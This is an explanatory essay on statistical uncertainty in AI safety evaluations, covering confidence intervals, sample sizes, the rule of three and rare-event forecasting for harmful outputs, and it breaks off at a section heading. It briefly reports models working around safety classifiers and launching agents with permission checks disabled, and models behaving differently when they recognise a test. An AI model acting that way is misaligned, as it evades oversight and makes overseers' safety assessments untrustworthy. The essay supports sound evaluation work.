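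The published version of the test has 322 questions. If Anthropic used all of them, Mythos 5.1's score of 58% has a margin of error of about five points either side from sampling alone. That would make it hard to distinguish from the scores of two earlier models, Claude Opus 5 (55%) and Claude Mythos 5 (59%). The order of those two models also reversed when Anthropic recently updated the software that runs the test. Under the old version, Opus 5 had scored 59% and Mythos 5 had scored 56%. Anthropic did not consider the changes meaningful, and the conclusion doesn't depend on them, because all these scores are far above the human experts' average of 22.1%.

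The result is less clear for the long virology tasks, which test whether a model can plan the whole process of acquiring a dangerous virus. Anthropic counts a score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one of them. Without the number of runs or any measure of their spread, readers can't tell whether a second round of testing would have put the score below 0.80. This mattered little here because Anthropic was already treating its models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons. If a model scored 0.79 and its developer concluded that it was safe, the developer should give readers much more information about the testing.

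In the DNA screening test, the model designs DNA fragments that could assemble into a virus without alerting the companies that synthesize them. Anthropic gave an interval for this result too, but it is "increasingly concerned" that scores are a poor guide to whether the designs would work biologically. It plans to drop the test from future reports.

The results of the exercises with people include counts but no confidence intervals. A reader can calculate the interval for a simple proportion from the counts alone. For example, 7 out of 9 has a 95% Wilson interval of about 45% to 94%. For an average such as 0.81, the reader also needs to know how much the individual scores varied.

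Estimating a sample size from a margin of error is less reliable than the reverse. Anthropic's figure of 94.67% (± 0.73%) for harmless responses implies about 3,600 independent prompts if 0.73 is half the width of a 95% interval, but about 950 if it is a standard error. If a rule could require only one number for results of this kind, the sample size would be the better choice.

For its expert red-teaming, Anthropic published the scoring rubric and a chart with one dot for each expert's rating. With so few experts, this is probably better than an average with a confidence interval, because readers can see the split among the chemists, which an average would have hidden.

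The rate in the last row of the table is hard to interpret without the number of outputs sampled. It covers rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare ones in which it launched other agents with permission checks disabled. A rate of 0.01% would mean a thousand cases in a sample of ten million outputs, but only one in a sample of ten thousand.

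Summaries also tend to replace statistics with words. In the executive summary of its September 2026 report on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic described the model's election integrity results as slightly lower than its predecessor's but "within the margin of error", without giving the results or the margin. Executive summaries have to leave things out, but many readers will read no further, just as many readers of medical papers stop at the abstract.

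### The November report on Mythos 5.2

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes several results from the biology section of the system card for Anthropic's next model, released in November. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants working on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 working on a scenario about rare-earth elements. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 57% to 93% and 64% to 96%, so these results don't distinguish the two scenarios. Both counts reflect what participants believed, since nobody counted had attempted the task without the model.

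Graders of the same exercise estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The passage Mowshowitz quotes gives no range for either estimate, and expert guesses about how long a hypothetical project would take are likely to vary a lot. The apparently large jump between these two models, released less than two months apart, is therefore uncertain.

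Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model fell short of the higher biological threshold but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what number would have crossed it. He says Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then judges by feel. That description is harsh, but Reed and colleagues had found the same gap in the 2025 reports. Confidence intervals wouldn't close it, because an interval is useful for a decision only if the reader knows the threshold.

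The misalignment results have a different gap, which is that the model may change its behavior when it recognizes a test. Anthropic looked for signs of this in the model's internal workings during simulated conversations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they appeared in 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

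A rise from 36% to 43% is stronger evidence of a real difference if it is based on more transcripts. With 100 independent transcripts for each model, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −7 to 21 percentage points, which includes zero. With 1,000 for each, it would run from about 3 to 11 points.

Sampling error was the lesser worry for cheema, who argues that Anthropic's wording and incomplete disclosure leave even the meaning of the 43% unclear, and that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changes when it suspects a test. If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being watched, its results in the rest of the alignment assessment are too favorable by an unknown amount. That amount matters more to a reader than whether the true share is 40% or 46%.

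These examples all come from one developer, so they don't show how OpenAI or Google DeepMind report results today. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 report does at least state the number of items in its biology forecasting test.

### METR's time horizons

Independent testers are freer than developers to publish awkward numbers. METR, one such tester, regularly gives a confidence interval with its best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time.

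Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, discusses METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally. The test had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and METR had often guessed how long the longest would take a human instead of timing someone. The model also solved nearly all the tasks. When a model fails so few, the data show that its horizon is long but give little information about how long.

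The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6. A reader who saw only "12 hours" and "16 hours" would conclude that the newer model was a third better, but the test was too easy to establish that.

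The wide intervals were useful here because they showed METR and its readers that the tasks were running out. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's latest evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They warned that the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure and devoted a section to robustness checks.

### Verdicts in words

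In a pre-release test, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reported that the model "generally outperformed" an early version of Mythos Preview, solving some tasks that no public model had solved in its earlier tests. The summary doesn't state how many tasks either model solved. METR had chosen the tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but it acknowledged that it did not have enough hard tasks to establish one. It still judged that the model was probably unable to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

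For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access to the model. METR reported that Mythos 5.2 was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable answers. METR based that conclusion mainly on one task, a constrained competition to train a small language model quickly, and on what Anthropic had told it.

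These are expert judgments that draw on many kinds of evidence, so a confidence interval around them would be artificial. The sample sizes behind them are still worth knowing, because a reader who learns that a conclusion rests on 38 tasks, or mostly on one task and an interview, can decide how much weight to give it.

METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR also judged that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup.

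The width of METR's interval matters because Anthropic uses a similar figure in its risk assessments. In September, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its threshold for automated research because the company had not seen a sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, and because the model was not close to replacing its researchers. METR's interval extends well above and well below a doubling, so a reader who saw only "about twice as fast" would not know how uncertain the estimate was. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since Anthropic counts only the part of the speedup due to AI. Mowshowitz objected when Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November.

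Readers can't check where METR's interval came from. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions, list the kinds of evidence affected, and publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

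### Government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute both test frontier models, often before release. In December 2024, the UK institute and CAISI's predecessor published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1. In the US part of the cyber testing, o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges and the best comparison model solved 35%, a difference of four challenges. Because the evaluation includes the number of challenges, readers can calculate a 95% Wilson interval for o1's score, which runs from about 31% to 60%.

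The UK institute's evaluation of Mythos Preview's cyber abilities, published in April 2026, also states its counts. The model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The confidence interval for its success rate is about 11% to 60%. One success is enough to establish the central finding, that the model could carry out the attack at all. Estimating how often it would succeed requires many more attempts, and estimating this for other networks requires more than one simulated network.

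### Benchmark papers and public leaderboards

Many practices in safety reports come from AI research in general. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% used statistical methods such as uncertainty estimates or significance tests to compare models. Because the review covered benchmark papers, it doesn't show how many results in safety reports have confidence intervals. It suggests, though, that AI developers who take a benchmark from the research literature will often find no statistical method supplied with it.

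In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that collects public evaluation results from leaderboards, papers and company documents, and applied it to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. Most of these results concern general abilities, such as mathematics and coding. The headline figures are easy to mistake for measures of statistical uncertainty.

| Finding | What it counts |
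|---|---|
| 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result | Combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring method. The details are settings such as the prompt format and the maximum length of an answer |
| Median completeness of 10.7% | The share of the monitor's documentation fields that are filled in for a typical benchmark |
| 98.2% had results from only one party | Pairs of a model and a benchmark |
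| 51.9% differed by more than a 5% threshold | Groups of results in which several organizations reported the same measure |

None of the four includes a count of confidence intervals or sample sizes. The completeness figure also depends partly on the monitor, which uses a language model to extract much of the information about benchmarks, so a field can be empty because nobody published the detail or because the software missed it. Reuel and colleagues also designed their list of fields to be broad and didn't expect evaluators to fill in every one.

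When a developer and a third party had both reported on the same thing, the third parties had filled in 16.6% of the reproducibility fields and the developers 0.0%. Developers know their own settings, so ignorance can't explain the difference.

When two organizations run a model on the same benchmark, they normally use the same questions, so luck in the choice of questions can't explain why their scores differ. Chance variation between runs may explain some of the difference, and different settings probably explain much of the rest. Only 1.8% of the pairs had results from more than one party, so nearly all published scores have no second result to compare them with.

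## How is the uncertainty of a benchmark score calculated?

A developer can calculate the uncertainty of a benchmark score from results it already has. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) collects the formulas for language-model tests, most of which survey researchers and economists have long known. Miller wrote the paper at Anthropic, whose reports still apply the method inconsistently. The calculation is simple when a model takes a large test once. It is harder when items resemble each other, when the test is small, when the model takes it several times, or when a reader wants to compare two models.

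### From a score to an interval

Miller treats the items in a benchmark as a random sample from a larger population, as in the earlier example of the 33 questions. The model's true score is its average over that population. If s₁ to sₙ are the scores on n items and s̄ is their average, the standard error is

SE = √[ Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1) / n ]

For items marked right or wrong, the standard error (SE) is almost exactly √[s̄(1 − s̄)/n], where s̄ is the fraction correct and n is the number of items. A score of 26 out of 33 has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The 95% interval is s̄ ± 1.96 × SE.

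Because n is under the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items. A model that scores 65.5% has a standard error of 0.7 points on MATH, which has 5,000 mathematics problems, and 3.7 points on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems.

Using the short formula for items that allow partial credit is a mistake. It makes the interval too wide, because scores such as 0.4 and 0.7 vary less than zeros and ones with the same average. Miller found this mistake in Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models, one of the few at the time to include intervals for ordinary benchmarks. The longer formula works for any kind of score.

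Miller suggests printing the number of items next to each benchmark's name and the standard error in parentheses under each score. A reader can then calculate an interval at any confidence level.

### When items come in groups

The formula assumes that each item provides independent information. Many benchmarks break this assumption because they include several questions about the same passage, or the same question in several languages.

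Miller's correction is the clustered standard error:

SE(clustered) = √[ SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ]

The sum covers every pair of different items i and j from the same group, in both orders. If the model tends to get both items right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If all the items in a group always had the same result, each group would count as a single observation.

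Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three public benchmarks. The first two test reading comprehension, and the third has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Items | Groups | Standard error, ignoring groups | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

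The correction triples the standard error for DROP, making it about as large as 1,000 independent questions would give, but has little effect for RACE-H. Readers can't tell how much the correction matters from the number of questions alone, so Miller recommends also reporting the number of groups.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect by drawing many small tests from a larger pool of school math problems. The problems were templates filled in with different names and numbers, and a small open model answered them. When each test had 100 problems from 100 templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When a test had 10 problems from each of 10 templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% intervals did not widen, and only 51% of them contained the score for the whole pool.

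A rough formula for this effect comes from survey sampling. If each group has m items and the correlation between items in a group is ρ, the variance (the square of the standard error) is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. In Qiu's data, ρ was about 0.74 for the templates but only about 0.04 for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs from 12 code repositories.

Anthropic's influence-operations test had 10 conversations from each of 16 scenarios, so the formula gives an effective sample size of 160/(1 + 9ρ). That is about 120 conversations if ρ is 0.04 and about 21 if it is 0.74. Anthropic could estimate ρ from its own data.

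The clustered formula needs a fair number of groups. Qiu tested a similar method, which resamples whole groups. Its 95% intervals contained the true pool score 85% of the time with 10 templates, 53% with tasks from two software repositories, and 0% with tasks from one, because a single repository provides no information about how repositories differ. Qiu did much better on ordinary scores by estimating ρ from earlier test results and widening the new intervals accordingly. A developer that gives every new model the same tests already has such results.

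### Small benchmarks

The number 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. The approximation can be poor when a benchmark has few questions, which is common when specialists must write them.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested confidence intervals by simulation. They picked true scores at random, generated 80,000 artificial sets of results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 items, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true score. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time.

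Bowyer and colleagues regard that as a serious failure. At 100 items, the error is small compared with the threefold error that grouping causes in DROP. But this is an average over all possible true scores, and the error is larger at some of them. Suppose a model's true score is 95% and the test has 33 items. The model will get every item right in about 18% of tests, and the formula then gives 100% ± 0, which excludes the true score. A few unusually low results also give intervals that miss it, so the "95%" interval contains the true score in only about 81% of tests. Many safety results, such as refusal rates, are close to 0% or 100%, where the formula is least accurate.

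For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. With p for the observed score and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson formula moves the middle of the interval toward 50% and keeps both limits between 0% and 100%. For a score of 19 out of 20, the usual formula gives an interval of 85% to 105%, and the Wilson formula gives 76% to 99%.

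The Bayesian version starts with a prior in which every true score from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After S correct answers out of n, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S), and its middle 95% is the credible interval. For 19 correct answers out of 20, this interval also runs from 76% to 99%.

The two approaches differ more in complicated cases. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with grouped items, Miller's clustered formula also failed to reach the right coverage, and only a Bayesian model of the groups did. That comparison somewhat favored the Bayesian method, because the simulated scores came from the same prior that the method assumed. In simulations with mismatched priors, the Bayesian method generally did no worse than the usual formula.

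Bowyer and colleagues deliberately avoid naming an exact number of items above which the usual formula is safe. Developers don't need such a threshold for right-or-wrong items, because the Wilson interval requires no more data and gives nearly the same result as the usual formula on a large test.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Language models usually answer with some randomness, so a developer may run each item several times. How much this helps depends on what the score is supposed to estimate.

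Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities that a benchmark score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected score on exactly the items in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its expected score on the wider population of similar items. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, published their report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

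Two sources of variation matter here. The model's success rate differs from item to item (between-item variance, B), and its answers to one item differ from run to run (within-item variance, W). With n items and K runs of each, the standard errors are

generalized accuracy: √[ (B + W/K) / n ]

benchmark accuracy: √[ W / (nK) ]

B is missing from the second formula because the items are fixed, so there is no luck in which ones the benchmark contains.

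Take a benchmark of 100 items on which a model averages 50%, with B = 0.15 and W = 0.10.

| Runs per item | Generalized accuracy: standard error | 95% interval | Benchmark accuracy: standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 40% to 60% | 3.2 points | 44% to 56% |
| 10 | 4.0 points | 42% to 58% | 1.0 point | 48% to 52% |
| 100 | 3.9 points | 42% to 58% | 0.3 points | 49% to 51% |

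Running the model more times on the same 100 items can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as the developer likes, but the standard error for generalized accuracy never falls below 3.9 points. With ten runs per item, this developer could truthfully report either 48% to 52% for benchmark accuracy or 42% to 58% for generalized accuracy. A requirement to give an interval is therefore incomplete unless the developer must also say what it is estimating.

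Most claims about dangerous capabilities concern generalized accuracy. A developer that tests a model on 33 questions about biological weapons wants to know whether the model could help with such work, and a malicious user will ask other questions too. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives two exceptions in which only the fixed items matter: a driving test with published questions and a set of important unsolved problems. A simulated attack on one specific network might be another.

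In the example, treating 100 items with 10 runs each as 1,000 independent answers gives a standard error of 1.6 points. This is too small for generalized accuracy, which has a standard error of 4.0 points, and too large for benchmark accuracy, which has a standard error of 1.0 points.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found the same problem in real data. They gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 models, with two versions of the prompt and five runs of each. For a typical model, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

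Repeated runs also gave Zhou and colleagues little extra precision in estimating how models would score on new problems. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the typical model's interval by only 14%, because on about 80% of the problems a model either passed all five runs or failed all five. They used a low temperature, the setting that controls randomness, and they expect a larger gain on benchmarks with more problems of middling difficulty. They still recommend two or three runs, since a single run can't separate the two kinds of variation.

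Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more consistent, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The between-item variance is 1/12 and the within-item variance is 1/6. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so the within-item variance disappears, but the between-item variance triples to 1/4. The total variance is 1/4 in both cases, so the score is now repeatable but predicts performance on new questions no more precisely than a single run did before.

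### NIST's test on 22 models

Keller and colleagues applied several methods to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). NIST's *New Report*, a web summary of the work, shows the intervals for GPQA-Diamond. The methods produced similar scores but intervals of quite different widths.

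For benchmark accuracy, the simple formula gave much wider intervals than necessary because it counted differences between items as noise. For generalized accuracy, the formula was valid, but averaging several runs per item gave narrower intervals. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so which one a developer reports can determine whether a new model appears to have improved.

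The narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy came from a generalized linear mixed model, a method that other fields have used for decades. In a simple version, the chance p that a language model gets an item right depends on the model's ability and the item's difficulty:

log[ p / (1 − p) ] = ability − difficulty

The statistician assumes that the difficulties follow a bell curve and uses all the answers to estimate the curve's width and each model's ability. Generalized accuracy is the average of p over the whole curve, instead of over just the items in the benchmark.

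The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, and the intervals may be wrong if the questions' difficulties don't follow the assumed curve. NIST says the method offers some ways to check this. The method also helps find unusual questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings had little relation to how hard the questions were for the 22 models.

An average score alone isn't enough to plan a test, as two BIG-Bench Hard tasks show. A set of models averaged about 83% on both a task about reading small tables and one about judging logical arguments. On the table task, the models were more consistent from run to run, and their success varied more between questions. Extra runs would therefore improve the precision of the logic score more than that of the table score, which would benefit mainly from new questions.

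### Comparing two models

Developers often compare a new model with its predecessor. Suppose the old model scores 60% on 200 items and the new one scores 62%. If all a reader has is the two scores, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE₁² + SE₂²) = √(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.62 × 0.38/200) = 4.9 points

The 95% interval for the difference runs from −7.6 to +11.6 points, so the results are compatible with either a large improvement or a substantial decline.

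This calculation ignores the fact that both models answered the same items. Items that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other, so much of the luck in the choice of items cancels out. A paired comparison takes the difference between the two models on each item and calculates the standard error of those differences. Equivalently, with r for the correlation between the two models' item scores,

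SE(paired) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

If r is 0.5, the standard error falls to 3.4 points and the interval runs from −4.8 to +8.8. This could happen if only the new model got 26 of the items right, only the old model got another 22 right, and the two models had the same result on the other 152. Those 152 items provide no evidence about which model is better, and a fair coin tossed 48 times could easily split 26 to 22.

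The developer can make the narrower comparison because it has the results for each item. An outsider with only two published percentages can't, but can estimate the paired standard error using a shortcut from Wang. Across many model pairs and benchmarks, Wang found that the paired standard error was usually close to √[p(1 − p)/n], the ordinary standard error of one model's score. The formula gives this value when r is about 0.5. For two models that score about 60% on 200 items, the shortcut gives a standard error of 3.5 points.

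Repeated runs are more useful in paired comparisons than for single scores. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, two typical models near 50% must differ by about 11 points to reach significance without pairing or repetition. Either one alone reduces this to about 8 points, and both together reduce it to between 2 and 4. Pairing removes much of the variation between items, leaving mostly the randomness of individual answers, which averaging over runs reduces. These estimates are compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that repetition gains little for single scores.

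Even with paired intervals, many rankings remain uncertain. Zhou and colleagues ranked their 16 models and compared each with the next, but in 12 of the 15 comparisons they could not tell from the data which model was better.

### How many items a comparison needs

The sample-size calculation for medical trials has a counterpart for paired benchmark scores. For 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the number of items is

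n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where δ is the smallest true difference worth detecting and V is the variance of the paired difference on a single item. V is about 0.24 in the comparison of 60% with 62%. Detecting a true difference of 2 points would take about 4,700 items. With 200 items, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect is nearly 10 points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives an example in which V = 1/9 and detecting a 3-point difference requires 969 items. Miller concludes from this that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 items. The example's value of V is wrong, since its assumptions give V = 1/12, which would require about 727 items. The example also assumes that the model's answers don't vary between runs. With right-or-wrong answers, one run each and V = 0.24, detecting the same difference would require about 2,100 items, so 1,000 is too few for many tests.

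Running a test more times can partly make up for having few items. In another of Miller's examples, running a 198-item test 10 times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes that leaderboards show, next to each gap between models, the smallest detectable difference and the number of available items divided by the number required. For the models at 60% and 62%, that ratio is 200/4,700, or about 0.04, which means the benchmark had almost no chance of showing which model was better.

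### Bars of one standard error

Charts of AI results often show error bars that extend one standard error on either side of the score. In a large sample, such a bar has about a 68% chance of containing the true score, so a reader who mistakes it for a 95% interval will underestimate the uncertainty. The chance is lower in very small samples and is only 58% with three observations, according to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*.

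Whether error bars show one standard error or a 95% interval matters most when readers check if two bars overlap. If two independent scores have equal standard errors and their one-standard-error bars just touch, the p-value for the difference between the scores is about 0.16, which is weak evidence. If their 95% intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.006, so two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant. Neither rule works for paired results, where the reader needs an interval for the difference itself.

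Experienced researchers also misread error bars. *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005) asked 473 researchers who had published articles in psychology, neuroscience and medicine to adjust two averages on a chart until they thought the difference was just significant. Many did not adequately distinguish confidence intervals from standard error bars, or see that it matters whether the averages come from the same subjects.

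*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026) found that most error bars in recent AI charts showed standard errors or had no clear label. METR's time-horizon chart was the only one Arawjo found with labeled 95% intervals. Anthropic described some of its bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", without saying whether they were standard errors or confidence intervals. The phrase also suggests that Anthropic resampled attempts at each problem, not the problems themselves, in which case the bars described accuracy on the benchmark itself.

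Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, describes the bars on its main chart as "a confidence interval of plus and minus one standard error". This is a 68% confidence interval, which would satisfy a rule that required only "a confidence interval". Epoch AI's score for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA-Diamond was 55% ± 3 points over 16 runs, while Anthropic had reported 65%. If the 3 points are one standard error, the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 61%. Anthropic's figure is outside this wider range too, and Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in how the two organizations ran the test.

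## Can a safety result be read without them?

Whether a safety result can be read without a sample size and confidence interval depends on what the developer claims. Readers learn almost nothing from "we saw no harmful behavior" unless they know how many tests were run. If the claim is that "the model broke into the network", they only need confirmation that the break-in happened. Claims that a model scores below a danger threshold, or is no more dangerous than its predecessor, usually need both a sample size and a confidence interval.

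### No failures seen

Surgeons faced this problem in the 1990s, when some began to report keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) collected published series of appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The true rate could still have been as high as 0.4% in some series and 12% in others, depending on the number of patients.

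Eypasch used the "rule of three", which the statistician Hanley had set out in 1983. If a failure has probability p in each test, the chance that n independent tests show no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so p is about 3/n. This is a one-sided 95% upper bound. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% at the upper end, so after 50 clean tests it extends to 7.1% instead of 5.8%.

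| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that rate would cause in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The last column applies only to uses that resemble the tests. If the 50 tests were requests for help with a weapon, the 5.8% bound applies to such requests, not to all the model's conversations. The bound is also not an estimate of the true rate, which may be zero.

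Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) suggested that mature AI testing should support claims such as a bad outcome being "less likely than 1 in 10000" under normal use. By the rule of three, supporting that claim would take 30,000 independent tests without a failure.

Drug researchers use the rule to explain what a study can show. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, the researchers thought they could recruit 1,250 users of the painkiller within two years. They calculated that if none of these users had liver problems, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000 with 95% confidence. But they expected about 16 cases, so they also planned a comparison group. An AI developer could state the same calculation in one sentence.

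How much a clean record shows also depends on how thoroughly the testers looked for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who read that a drug caused no serious harm to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. If an automated grader catches only half of a model's harmful answers, zero detected failures in n tests gives an upper bound of about 6/n on the rate of harmful answers, twice the usual 3/n.

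### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

No developer can have experts read three million answers for every kind of harm. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events that are almost impossible to observe in testing will still happen with some frequency once the public uses a model. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each test.

Evaluators can measure how close a model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful behavior. Two queries may both get a refusal on the first try, although one would elicit the behavior once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

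Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Among the highest scores, the share of queries S that exceed a given score roughly follows

ln S = aψ + b

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Setting S to 1/100,000, for example, gives a forecast for the most dangerous query out of 100,000.

The researchers tested this forecasting method on Claude models with computer-generated requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than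 those that are too high because they falsely reassure developers.

The method relies on ten queries, so an unlucky test set can skew its forecasts. Jones and colleagues assumed that later queries would resemble the test queries, but real attackers adapt. Most of their misuse experiments measured the probability of one harmful answer, which takes little compute but leaves out other wordings that would be just as useful to an attacker. They leave uncertainty estimates for the forecasts to future work.

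In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much a single attempt per query can miss. They put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. When each model gave only its most predictable answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 randomly varied answers per request, Llama had responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%.

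Generating 10,000 answers per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled answers from this altered version, and corrected for the change:

estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

Here k is the number of answers, p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of answer x under the original and altered models, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. A harmful answer that is a thousand times more likely under the altered model than under the original counts as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, this method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Judging tests only by sample size would rank those 500 samples below 5,000 ordinary ones, even though the 500 can reveal more about rare failures. The method requires access to the model's weights,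 and any mistakes the automated grader makes will affect the estimates.

Small changes in wording can greatly raise the estimated chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more likely to draw a harmful answer. For one request about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with one of the rephrasings. A thousand harmless answers to one wording would therefore be weak evidence about how a model will respond to another wording.

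Newer methods aim to make such estimates with less computation. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort toward unfinished answers that seem to be heading for the harmful result. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities as low as one in a billion. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities, so five steps of 1 in 10 give 1 in 100,000. A developer that used one of these methods would need to report the method as well as the number of samples, because the rule of three would not apply.

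### Below the danger threshold

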